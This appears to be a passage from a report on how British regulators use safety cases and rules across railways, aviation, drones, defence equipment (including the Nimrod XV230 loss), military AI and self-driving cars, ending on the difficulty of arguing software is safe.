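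The *Second post implementation review of the ROGS* lists quicker, less bureaucratic certification and more inspection on the ground among the aims of the new regime. It recommended leaving the regulations as they were, but its evidence was thin. The Regulatory Policy Committee's official opinion on the review, *Railway and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations (ROGS)*, reports that only 9% of the companies with duties under the regulations responded to the survey. Parliament has since amended the regulations several times, and Britain kept their structure almost unchanged after leaving the European Union. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Guide to ROGS*, which covers amendments up to 2023, companies' day-to-day duties stayed the same.

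### Arguing that new signalling is safe

A certificate covers a company's general way of managing risk. When the company wants to change the railway itself, it has to make a more specific argument. On the main line, it does this using the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment. This too began as European law, and Britain has kept it.

The company proposing the change first decides whether it is "significant". The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2018) lists six criteria:

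- how bad a failure could be
- how new the change is, to the industry or to the company
- how complex it is
- how hard it would be to monitor
- how hard it would be to reverse
- what it adds up to when combined with other recent changes

The last criterion stops a company from dividing a large change into small ones to avoid the procedure. But the criteria have no thresholds, and the independent assessor cannot question the company's decision, although the regulator may check how the company reached it.

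Replacing trackside signals with a system that shows instructions on a screen in the driver's cab is a significant change. The company defines the new system and its boundaries, identifies the hazards and keeps a record of them. It can then use any of three methods to show that each risk is acceptable: following a recognised code of practice that deals with the hazard, comparing the system with a similar one that has proved safe in similar conditions, or estimating the risk directly from how often the hazard is likely to occur and how much harm it would do. A single project will probably use all three. For example, an established standard may cover the radio equipment, while the company has to estimate the risk of a driver misreading the new screen.

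For electronic systems, the company can use fixed numerical targets. A failure that could lead directly to an accident with many deaths must happen no more than once in a billion operating hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous running. If the accident could kill at least one person but would affect very few, the limit is once in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years. Once the company has shown that it meets the target, it need not reduce that risk any further, whereas the ALARP test sets no fixed stopping point. Nobody can observe a system for 114,000 years, and according to the regulator's guidance, a record of safe service is unlikely to be enough for equipment of this kind, so the company also needs evidence about how engineers designed and checked it.

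An independent body then assesses the work. It may be part of the same company if it has separate management and is free from commercial pressure. After receiving its report, the company signs a declaration that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level. The company may disagree with the report if it records its reasons. Where the new equipment needs official authorisation before entering service, the 2018 guidance says that the regulator will accept the declaration unless the regulator can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. The offshore rule is nearly the reverse, since the operator has to satisfy the regulator.

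Under the common safety method, the declaration serves as the claim and the hazard record holds much of the argument, though the method does not use the term "safety case". Suppliers of electronic signalling write documents called safety cases because EN 50129, the European standard for their products, requires them. Cab signalling on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales went into service with this kind of assurance but failed in 2017.

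On tramways, heritage railways and other railways off the main line, the operator appoints an independent competent person to check any new equipment that brings a significant new risk. Before 2006 the safety regulator approved such equipment itself. Heritage railways opposed the change, partly because most had not had to pay for the regulator's approval and the smaller ones had no suitable expert of their own. The Department for Transport replied that regulators should give direct approval only where risks are highest, and that whoever introduces new equipment is best placed to control its risks.

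### Aircraft and air traffic control

An aircraft manufacturer agrees with the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, which published requirements apply to its design, and then shows by test, analysis or inspection that the design meets each of them. It does not have to write a safety case. For a large airliner, one requirement is that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds using only half the exits, and the manufacturer does not have to justify the 90-second limit.

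Some of the requirements call for judgement. Manufacturers have to analyse how systems could fail, show that the most dangerous failures are extremely improbable, and meet a list of objectives for software. But the authority has already decided what they must demonstrate, so no single document has to argue that the whole aircraft is acceptably safe.

Air traffic control is harder to standardise. Each airport and control centre has its own airspace, traffic, equipment and procedures, and its safety depends on how these work together with the controllers. Under UK Regulation (EU) 2017/373, the provider of an air traffic service must produce a complete and valid argument for each change to its "functional system", meaning its combination of people, procedures and equipment. The argument must generally show that the service will be at least as safe after the change as before. The provider can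 justify a temporary reduction in safety if a later improvement will make up for it, or a permanent one if the change has other benefits.

An airport that wants its controllers to watch the runway on camera screens instead of through tower windows goes through a four-stage approval process.

1. **Notification.** The provider sends the CAA a form, SRG 1430, with the relevant documents. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Change management and change notification process* sets a minimum of 30 days' notice, though a project of this size would need far more. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Change Notification form SRG 1430* (2025) also has questions about cyber security, which matter here because the pictures travel over a network.
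2. **The supporting case.** The provider identifies what could go wrong, such as a picture that freezes without the controller noticing. It sets measurable criteria for safety and gathers evidence that the new system will meet them, perhaps from trials in which controllers use the screens while colleagues in the old tower remain in charge.
3. **The decision to review.** The CAA does not examine every case in full. Under the regulation, it must review a change if the possible consequences are severe enough, given how likely it is that the argument will be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. The camera tower would almost certainly qualify, whereas replacing a radio with a newer model of the same type might not.
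4. **Approval.** Changes to the functional system need the CAA's approval before they go into use. If it reviews the case and finds the argument invalid, it rejects the change and the airport keeps its tower.

The provider must also tell the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) if the project changes materially after notification. This prevents a provider from getting approval for one system and then installing another. An earlier issue of the CAA's *Form SRG1430* (2025) gives examples of material changes, including a change in the safety risks or a timetable shift of more than 30 days.

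Sujan and colleagues found several difficulties with safety cases in aviation. The systems are so technical that a report short enough to read may leave out what the reader needs to understand them. Regulators may not have enough people with the right knowledge to review the cases. Providers and regulators also discuss safety outside the safety case, and if the case has little connection with those discussions, the provider may write it only to comply. The Civil Aviation Authority has since given reviewers a standard method in *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2021), first published in 2019. The method should make decisions more consistent, but the document's 208 pages suggest that a proper review takes a lot of work.

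### Drones: from argument to grading

The CAA has recently moved in the opposite direction for drones. Simple, low-risk flights need no individual permission. Riskier ones fall into the "specific category" and need the CAA's authorisation. A ready-made risk assessment covers many routine jobs, such as inspecting a roof with a drone that weighs under 25 kilograms and stays in the pilot's sight. For more ambitious flights, such as following a power line beyond the pilot's sight, the operator used to write an operating safety case, which described the flight, its hazards and the precautions in the operator's own terms.

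On 23 April 2025 the UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment (UK SORA) replaced the operating safety case. UK SORA is a British version of a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. sUAS News' *CAA UK SORA Update* (2025) reports that the CAA recognises it as an acceptable means of complying with the legal duty to assess risk. Authorisations based on operating safety cases remained valid until they expired.

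Under UK SORA the operator follows a fixed sequence. It classifies the risk of meeting other aircraft and the risk to people on the ground, which depends on factors such as the drone's size and how many people live below. Those two classes determine a grade from 1 to 6. The grade determines which safety objectives the operator must meet, as the drone retailer heliguy's *UK SORA and Regulatory Services* explains. A separate level sets the precautions against the drone straying outside its planned area.

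Operators still choose how to meet each objective and supply the evidence, such as flight logs and design specifications, but they no longer have to argue how much safety is enough. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA)* describes the old method as primarily qualitative and the new one as more quantitative, with a target level of safety already set.

For the more demanding flights, an approved outside company can assess whether the drone itself is fit to fly. FlightGlobal reports that one such company, AtkinsRéalis, will make recommendations to the CAA, which then decides. HSE had a similar arrangement for train operators' safety cases after 2000, except that the company that ran the track made the recommendation.

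### When regulators prefer rules

The CAA said in its *Digitising Specific Category Operations (DiSCO) project overview* that it made the switch to approve simple applications faster, treat applicants consistently and cope with growing demand. If hundreds of operators want to inspect power lines, reading a separate argument from each is slow, and two reviewers may reach different answers about the same flight. A grading scheme takes more work to design but much less to apply. There are few air traffic providers, and their systems differ enough that a common scheme would save little work.

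The number of applicants cannot be the whole explanation, because few companies build airliners. Thousands of aircraft worldwide may share one approved design, so it is worthwhile for authorities to agree on detailed requirements and improve them after each accident. By contrast, an argument that one control centre is safe is of limited use for another.

Rules also suit applicants who cannot easily make their own case that they are safe. Small heritage railways wanted the regulator to go on approving their equipment because they would otherwise have to hire an expert. A one-person drone business is in a similar position. Large companies like Network Rail can afford specialists and know their own systems better than any regulator does.

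New technology is usually easier to regulate through safety arguments than through fixed rules, but a regulator with enough expertise can also write new rules as the technology appears. When an aircraft design has a feature that the existing requirements do not cover, the authority issues special conditions that the manufacturer must also meet.

Using both approaches in one industry creates a problem when a single system falls under both. A data link that carries controllers' instructions to an airliner depends on equipment on board, which the manufacturer has shown to meet requirements, and equipment on the ground, which the air traffic provider has argued is safe. Sujan and colleagues concluded that aviation needed to bring the two kinds of certification closer together.

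## Defence equipment and the loss of Nimrod XV230

Every aircraft on the UK Military Aircraft Register needs a safety case, unlike a civil airliner. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205*, which sets this requirement, explains that military aircraft often have new and unusual capabilities, and that a simple risk assessment would not show how their risks add up or affect one another. Military ships, vehicles and weapons also need safety cases.

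The Ministry of Defence buys, owns and operates this equipment, and also employs the people who regulate it. A defence regulator that refuses a safety case therefore holds up its own department's project, whereas a nuclear regulator holds up somebody else's. A charter protects the independence of the ministry's internal safety regulators, but Sujan and colleagues found that the ministry had not always given its many roles enough organisational support.

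### What the ministry asks of contractors

The Ministry of Defence obtains safety cases from its suppliers by writing Defence Standard 00-56 into their contracts. An interim version of the standard appeared in 1991. Issue 2, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (1996), made the safety case an essential part of procurement, and the ministry gradually added similar requirements to its internal rules for ships, land systems and aircraft. According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, Issue 3, published in January 2005, stopped prescribing particular processes and required suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments and compelling evidence.

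The current version is Issue 8, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). Its main change was to replace every "should" with "shall", because "should" had left room for commercial disputes. The ministry can still remove requirements that do not suit a particular contract, and bidders must state which clauses they will not meet and why. The contract therefore determines how much evidence the ministry will receive. The ministry ran into problems when it bought Chinook Mk3 helicopters under a contract that did not secure the evidence it needed to clear their software for flight.

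Under Issue 8, the contractor first agrees a safety management plan with the ministry, then looks for hazards from all credible causes, including human error, cyber attack and equipment that does harm while working normally. It records the hazards in a hazard log and keeps all its safety data in an "information set", which includes the safety case. Few people in the ministry will read all of this, so the contractor also writes shorter documents for particular readers.

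| Document | Reader | What the reader uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case report | The official accountable for buying the equipment | Deciding whether the risk is acceptable |
| Information set safety summary | Engineers who connect the equipment to other systems, and its operators | Checking what the contractor has assumed |
| Command summary | The commander accountable for the equipment in service | Managing the risk to life in use |

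Only an accountable person in the ministry may judge that a risk is tolerable and ALARP. The contractor usually knows more about the engineering and the ministry knows more about how the forces will use the equipment, so both sit on a safety committee that oversees the work.

The contractor appoints an auditor to check that its staff have followed the plan. The ministry may appoint its own independent safety assessor, whom the standard also calls an auditor and who can also question whether the plan was adequate. The contractor must give this person reasonable access to the information set. The standard's wording is "if one is appointed", so a contract can go ahead without an assessor. The standard also sets no requirements for safety culture, on the grounds that nobody can enforce a culture through a contract.

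### Equipment cases and operational cases

The contractor's safety case covers the equipment, but the ministry also needs to know whether its own people can use it safely. For example, the manufacturer of an armoured vehicle might show that a trained crew can drive it safely on roads with the headlights on. If a regiment then wants to drive it across a desert at night without lights, the brakes and steering are the same, but the manufacturer's argument does not cover the danger of driving into a ditch or over a sleeping soldier.

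The commander accountable for the regiment's safety starts from the equipment case and writes an operating safety case for whatever is different. The operating case might limit the vehicle's speed, require night-vision equipment and set aside areas where soldiers may sleep. A large system may need a hierarchy of safety cases, with separate ones for the engine, weapons and radio beneath the case for the whole vehicle.

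The safety management rules that the Ministry of Defence (2026) reissued in September link safety case reports to the points at which a project needs approval to continue. At those points, the ministry can stop the project or change the design while changes are still fairly cheap.

### The fire on XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, an RAF surveillance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air before a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* recounts that the fire breached the pressure hull within a minute. The crew turned towards Kandahar and sent a Mayday, but the aircraft exploded in the air, killing all 14 people on board. It was the largest loss of life for British forces in a single incident since the Falklands War.

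The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. The review had no statutory powers, was based in ministry premises and used some ministry staff. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, nevertheless thought that its conclusions and its naming of individuals left no doubt about its independence.

The executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* traces the fire to three design decisions. Around 1969 the manufacturer fitted a hot-air duct through a compartment beside a fuel tank. Around 1979 its successor company connected an extra air-conditioning unit to the duct. Around 1989 the same company made permanent changes to let the aircraft refuel in flight, which meant fuel could overflow into the compartment. The pipes could reach 400 degrees.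 The compartment had no fire suppression system, and the crew could not get into it.

Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could recover it, so they relied on photographs and recording equipment. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, though a leaking pipe coupling was also possible.

### How its safety case failed

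New regulations required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002. BAE Systems, which had inherited the Nimrod design, began work on the Nimrod safety case in 2001 and completed the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted until 2005 and cost several hundred thousand pounds.

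BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some had both labels, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct. For many of the open hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company deliberately did not tell the ministry how many hazards were unresolved, and gave the impression that it had finished the job.

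The project team and QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading the reports. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully and never properly appointed an independent safety assessor. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting, and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The project team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and marked H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, while this work was under way, a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave said should have been a "wake up call".

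These failures arose from a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the RAF had been refuelling the aircraft through the permanent system for only about half of that time and had used the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s. The aircraft were also getting older. Fuel leaks had been so common in the 1970s and 1980s that people stopped regarding them as a warning.

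The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss might have raised some of these points, but nobody involved them. Very few even knew the safety case existed, as Haddon-Cave told a nuclear industry conference (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017).

Haddon-Cave criticised ten individuals: three at BAE Systems, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two senior officers who had run the ministry's logistics organisation. That organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years while also deciding whether its old aircraft were safe. A 1998 report had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod fleet, but the ministry gave it too little attention. Without delays to the Nimrod's replacement, XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006.

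Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. Nobody can prove what the Ministry of Defence would have done with a better safety case, particularly when it was short of money and needed the aircraft. But it could have stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air, which would have removed the most likely source of the fuel. It had done so by the time the review appeared.

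### Paper safety and the proposed remedies

Haddon-Cave called the wider problem "paper safety", meaning that organisations produced documents declaring equipment safe instead of working to make it safe. He listed twelve faults in military safety cases. Consultants who had perhaps never seen the equipment wrote long reports in obscure language, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. For older aircraft, they dug out decades-old design papers and ignored the effects of age. Auditors checked whether the process was right but seldom asked whether the argument was true.

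Haddon-Cave also thought the method encouraged bias, because an author who sets out to show that an aircraft is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. He gave the same warning about Goal Structuring Notation, in which a diagram that starts from the claim "the system is safe" can lead its author towards that conclusion. He had seen diagrams several yards long and thought their complexity gave people false comfort. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York had advised him that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled and point out where more work is needed.

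Witnesses had already made some of these complaints about the railways. They told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove collision that safety cases written by consultants did not work and that auditors checked paperwork without checking what was happening in practice. ONR, the nuclear regulator, later included an appendix on the Nimrod findings in its guide for inspectors.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change how the ministry produced them. He made these recommendations:

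- Rename them "Risk Cases", and define one as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".
- Have the regulator and the armed services write them, instead of industry.
- Give the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major part in the work.
- Keep one concise case for each type of aircraft throughout its life, supported by a single risk register.
- Put military airworthiness under an independent authority.

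The last of these went beyond the safety case itself, because a shorter document written in-house would not have helped much if the same overstretched organisation had still been the only one to check it.

### What the ministry changed

The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying. The ministry also made senior commanders, known as operating duty holders, personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. Their safety cases must cover how crews use and maintain an aircraft as well as its design. After inquiries into accidents involving Lynx and Tornado aircraft, for example, the Authority required duty holders to consider in their safety cases whether to fit collision warning systems and flight recorders.

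The ministry did not adopt the name "Risk Case". Defence Standard 00-56 still describes a safety case as an argument that a system is safe, and contractors still write the cases for their equipment. That is hard to avoid with a new aircraft, because the manufacturer has most of the design information. The ministry must therefore be able to read and challenge the cases it receives, which the Nimrod project team failed to do.

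Progress was slow. Ten years after the review, the Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) reported that people used the term "safety case" inconsistently, and that the procurement team often still led the work and focused on the equipment. The Authority's audits found that people poorly understood what a robust safety case required, especially when new aircraft were entering service. These audits did examine whether safety cases were useful, which Haddon-Cave had said earlier audits seldom did.

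The Military Aviation Authority has since tightened the rules. Issue 8 of RA 1205 requires independent assurance of the safety case before an aircraft enters service, and the duty holder must obtain fresh assurance every year. If the reviewers read the safety case, this annual check should make it harder to neglect. The authority also publishes a manual on air system safety cases, with a chapter on common mistakes that uses the Nimrod as its main example.

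### AI in military systems

The Ministry of Defence's main policy on AI is Joint Service Publication 936. Part 1, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to uses as different as target recognition and personnel software. It requires the team to analyse any safety risks from the AI and include them in the safety case for the wider system, but does not require a separate safety case for the AI. Where appropriate, the team must also show compliance with Defence Standard 00-56 and with 00-55, the companion standard for software.

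Suppose the navy wants an uncrewed boat that uses AI to recognise swimmers and other vessels. Under the directive, the team would:

1. Define the conditions in which the AI has to work, such as daylight and moderate waves.
2. Analyse the hazards that the AI introduces, including faults in its training data, and pass any new ones to the engineers responsible for the whole boat.
3. Keep separate data for training the AI, testing it during development and verifying the result.
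4. Test it throughout the defined conditions, including at their limits, and show that it behaves safely outside them, perhaps by stopping in fog.
5. Monitor the AI and its surroundings in service, and after any retraining test both its old and its new behaviour.

The team has difficulty connecting the tests to the claim that the boat is safe. Engineers can trace a requirement such as "avoid swimmers" to particular instructions in conventional software, but often cannot do so with machine learning, because the system has learned the behaviour from examples. The Military Aviation Authority (2025) warned that the resulting risks may be hard to quantify in the safety case, and said it could not yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to contain the AI's mistakes. On the boat, a simple radar device could cut the engine whenever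 something came too close, regardless of the AI's output.

Under the directive, AI "must not be adopted" where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk. The directive sets no threshold and leaves the people who own the risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate. Its cover note calls the policy an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. A project under pressure to deliver could use that latitude, much as the Nimrod team accepted recommendations for "further work". The ministry has promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the November 2024 version was due for review by November 2026.

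## Road vehicles and self-driving cars

Before an ordinary new car goes on sale in Britain, its manufacturer needs type approval. Like an aircraft manufacturer, it must show that the design meets published requirements, which for cars cover brakes, lights, crash protection and so on. British regulators do not ask for a safety case. Car makers write them because ISO 26262, an international engineering standard first published in 2011, requires one for electrical and electronic systems. No statute obliges car makers to follow the standard, but they commonly write it into contracts with their suppliers. Safety cases are now entering British road regulation for self-driving cars, mostly through government guidance and a draft United Nations regulation.

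### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

The standard deals with malfunctions in systems such as electronic steering and braking. The manufacturer works out how each system could go wrong and in which driving situations that would matter. It then scores each combination of malfunction and situation on three scales.

| Scale | Question | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly could people be hurt? | 0 to 3 |
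| Exposure | How often is the car in this situation? | 0 to 4 |
| Controllability | How hard would it be for the driver or others to avoid the harm? | 0 to 3 |

If none of the scores is zero, their sum gives the grade, called an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. A total of 10 is grade D, the strictest; 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality control. The grade determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the safeguards.

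An electronic steering lock could engage while the car is moving. On a motorway somebody could die (3), cars are often on motorways (4), and the driver can do almost nothing (3), so the hazard scores 10 and gets grade D. At walking pace in a car park, the likely injuries are light (1), the situation is just as common (4), and the driver can brake (1), so the hazard scores 6, which is below grade A.

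The controllability score assumes that somebody is driving. In a driverless car with no other means of stopping, the car park hazard would score 3 for controllability and rise to grade B. A self-driving car can also cause harm when nothing has broken, for example if its software mistakes a cyclist for a road sign. That kind of error is outside the scope of ISO 26262, but a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers it.

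### Early safety cases for cars

ISO 26262 defines a safety case as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence from the development work shows they have been met. But under one clause, the safety case should also "progressively compile the work products", meaning the documents that engineers produce during development. *Safety Case Standards and Experience*, a post on a system safety mailing list, argues that the definition is binding and that a company without an argument has not complied. A company in a hurry could still read the clause as asking only for a collection of documents.

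Many seem to have done so. Birch, Rivett and colleagues (2013) examined the problem in *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment*. Most of the nine worked for car makers, suppliers or engineering consultancies. Drawing on this paper, Sujan and colleagues report that early cases concentrated on process. The worst were bulky documents that did little more than comply with the letter of the standard. Others lacked focus, repeated information available elsewhere or expressed it in unsuitable ways.

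For the steering lock, a record of process might show that the engineers held a hazard review and everyone signed the minutes. An argument would explain why the lock cannot engage above walking pace, perhaps because two independent speed sensors must both read zero first, and would cite the tests that support this. A reviewer can dispute the argument but would find little to dispute in the record of process.

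*Managing an ISO 26262 Safety Case* (2016) notes that ISO 26262 gives no practical guidance on how to develop the safety case or how an assessor should evaluate its argument. Sujan and colleagues found no published evidence on what the safety case added for a company that already followed the rest of the standard, and no agreement on this within the industry.

### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

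The Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, after a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. Most of it is not yet in force. When it is, the Secretary of State for Transport will have to publish a statement of safety principles and use it to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

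The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) includes a draft statement of ten principles. Most are about behaviour that an examiner could observe, such as obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding to the emergency services. Another is that vehicles should operate only within the limits of their design. The department left out cyber security and the ability to explain the vehicle's decisions because it thinks other rules can handle them better.

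A vehicle that has type approval will then need authorisation. To get it, the vehicle must be designed to drive itself safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Under the Act, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

Each authorised vehicle will have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its manufacturer or software developer, which will be responsible for how it drives. If a car drives itself for only part of a journey, the person in the driving seat will be immune from prosecution for how it drives during that part, but must take over when the car issues a proper request. If a car does not need anyone in the driving seat, a licensed operator will also be responsible for matters such as roadworthiness and breakdowns, as the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles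 Call for Evidence* explains.

Once vehicles are authorised, the Secretary of State must monitor them and report each year on whether their performance matches the principles. The regulator will be able to demand data, order a company to fix a fault, fine it, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Independent inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or misstate safety information, which gives the people who sign a safety case a personal reason to check that it is accurate.

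### Where the rules require a safety case

Part 5 of the Act, on permits for carrying passengers, came into force on 15 May 2026 together with its regulations. The government expects to bring in the rest in the second half of 2027. Its consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, and it had not yet consulted on the details of authorisation when it published the draft principles. In the meantime, ministers can list a vehicle as self-driving under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018.

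| Activity | Is a safety case required? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with a safety driver | A code of practice advises one, but has no statutory force | Available |
| Pilot without a safety driver | Yes, under the pilot guidance | Open to applications |
| Permit to carry passengers | No, but the applicant needs a "deployment safety plan" | In force |
| Full authorisation | Probably, through type approval under the UN regulation | Due in the second half of 2027 |

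The permit's deployment safety plan covers the risks of carrying passengers, such as an assault in the car or an evacuation after a breakdown. Even with a permit, a vehicle with nobody at the wheel must meet the pilot requirements, including the safety case for its driving.

The clearest requirements for authorisation are in the draft UN regulation on automated driving systems. It requires a safety management system, an assessment of the manufacturer's test methods, and a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. In June 2026 the department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027, if countries adopted it. British officials already use the draft to assess pilot schemes.

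### What a pilot has to submit

A company that wants to run driverless taxis meets an obstacle from 1986, when ministers made it an offence to leave a motor vehicle unattended on the road in certain conditions. A car with nobody in it is likely to break that rule all day. The company therefore applies for a vehicle special order, which exempts named vehicles from particular regulations and attaches conditions. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) lists what the application must contain:

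- a safety case for the driving system and its development
- a safety management system that stays in place throughout the pilot
- evidence that the operator can detect problems during journeys, maintain the vehicles and handle incidents
- proof of insurance and of protection against cyber attack
- a description of any remote assistance, which may only advise the vehicle and not drive it

The guidance defines a safety case in much the same words as the Ministry of Defence does. The case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. If one of the listed assessments does not suit the vehicle, the applicant may propose another and explain why it is equivalent.

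The Vehicle Certification Agency, which handles these applications, first audits the company's processes. It then assesses the safety case and runs its own spot tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The spot tests matter because their results can contradict the safety case. If the application succeeds, the company must report serious occurrences within 24 hours and give notice of significant software changes before making them. Ministers can refuse the order, and the agency may revoke it if the company breaks the conditions.

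To carry passengers, the company also needs a permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency. The department decided to limit the first permits to 12 to 18 months, although the legal maximum is five years. The *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) gives the reasons. A taxi service also needs the consent of every local licensing authority where it operates. In London this is Transport for London, which can block a service even if the national agencies are satisfied with the safety case.

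Uber and the British company Wayve avoided this route when they began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. Their cars have private hire licences, so a licensed driver has to sit at the wheel and remains legally responsible. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a year. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that, on the day after the launch, no operator had completed even the first stage of London's driverless permit process.

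### How safe is safe enough?

The phrase "careful and competent" has drawn objections since the government first proposed it. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, reports that a few respondents pointed out that the courts have never fixed an absolute standard for careless driving, and therefore none for careful driving. The department's answer is to test behaviour, and its agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. An examiner can see whether a car leaves enough room for a cyclist without having to define "careful".

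The driving test works for people partly because a learner who passes it brings a general understanding of the world to situations that the test left out. Software may lack that understanding, and some respondents warned that identical vehicles could all go wrong in the same situation. The department considers that if a vehicle shows the right behaviours, such vehicles will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. A safety case most needs to justify this inference, but the department mostly assumes it in the consultation.

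Other respondents wanted a number, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department replied that British pilots will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met one. A rough calculation bears this out for deaths:

- About 1,600 people a year die on British roads, over some 330 billion vehicle miles, or one death for every 200 million miles or so.
- To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, a fleet would need to drive about three times that distance, 600 million miles, without a single death.
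- Fifteen taxis driving 50,000 miles a year each would take 800 years.

Injuries are much more common, so checking a target based on them would take fewer miles. But the department warns that police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and any such figure would be available only after ministers had decided whether to authorise the vehicle.

Larger fleets in the United States have produced more data. The department cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Waymo supplied the data for both studies. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced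 that such results would carry over to London's complicated streets.

The draft principles partly reflect this point. They require any comparison with human drivers to be with sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in similar places and circumstances. The American figures alone would not meet that requirement.

Many critics think the standard is too low. They say the public expects machines to be much safer than people, as it does on railways and in aircraft. But PACTS (2024), a council that advises Parliament on transport safety, called the standard a high bar. The department argues that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so matching a careful driver would make the roads safer. It adds that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that inventing one would delay the benefits. The argument about delay is reasonable if the vehicles reach the standard, but it does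 not explain why a manufacturer that has reached it should be free to ignore a cheap improvement that the ALARP test would require.

Some respondents also objected that the government would rely too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases, and compared this unfavourably with the regulation of medicines. The audits and spot tests in the pilot scheme partly address this, provided the agency has enough specialists to carry them out. Other respondents suggested judging the quality of the engineering before deployment and comparing the vehicles with human drivers later, as data accumulates. The government's plan is similar, but the later comparison will protect road users only if ministers are willing to withdraw authorisation from a service people have come to rely on.

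## How software is argued to be safe enough

Self-driving cars, railway signalling, reactor shutdown systems and military helicopters all depend on software, and it is unusually hard to argue that software is safe enough. Engineers can estimate how soon a valve will wear out from the history of thousands of similar valves. Software fails instead because of mistakes or omissions in its design that were there on its first day in service, and it may run for years before it receives the inputs that expose them.

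Small errors in software can also have large effects. One wrong character may make no difference, or may make a program do the opposite of what its author intended. By contrast, a bolt that is 1% too thin makes a joint slightly weaker, so an engineer who has tested the joint at two loads can be fairly confident about the loads in between. Testing a program with every possible input is rarely practical, because even 20 on-off inputs have more than a million combinations, not counting the order in which they arrive.

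Duplication, the usual remedy for unreliable hardware, helps much less with software. If a pump fails once in 100 attempts, and a second pump fails independently at the same rate, both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts. But two copies of one program have the same faults, so they may fail together when they receive the same inputs. Engineers can instead have two teams write different programs. Even then, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for nuclear inspectors, describes it as an open question how to show that two complex systems will not fail on the same occasions.

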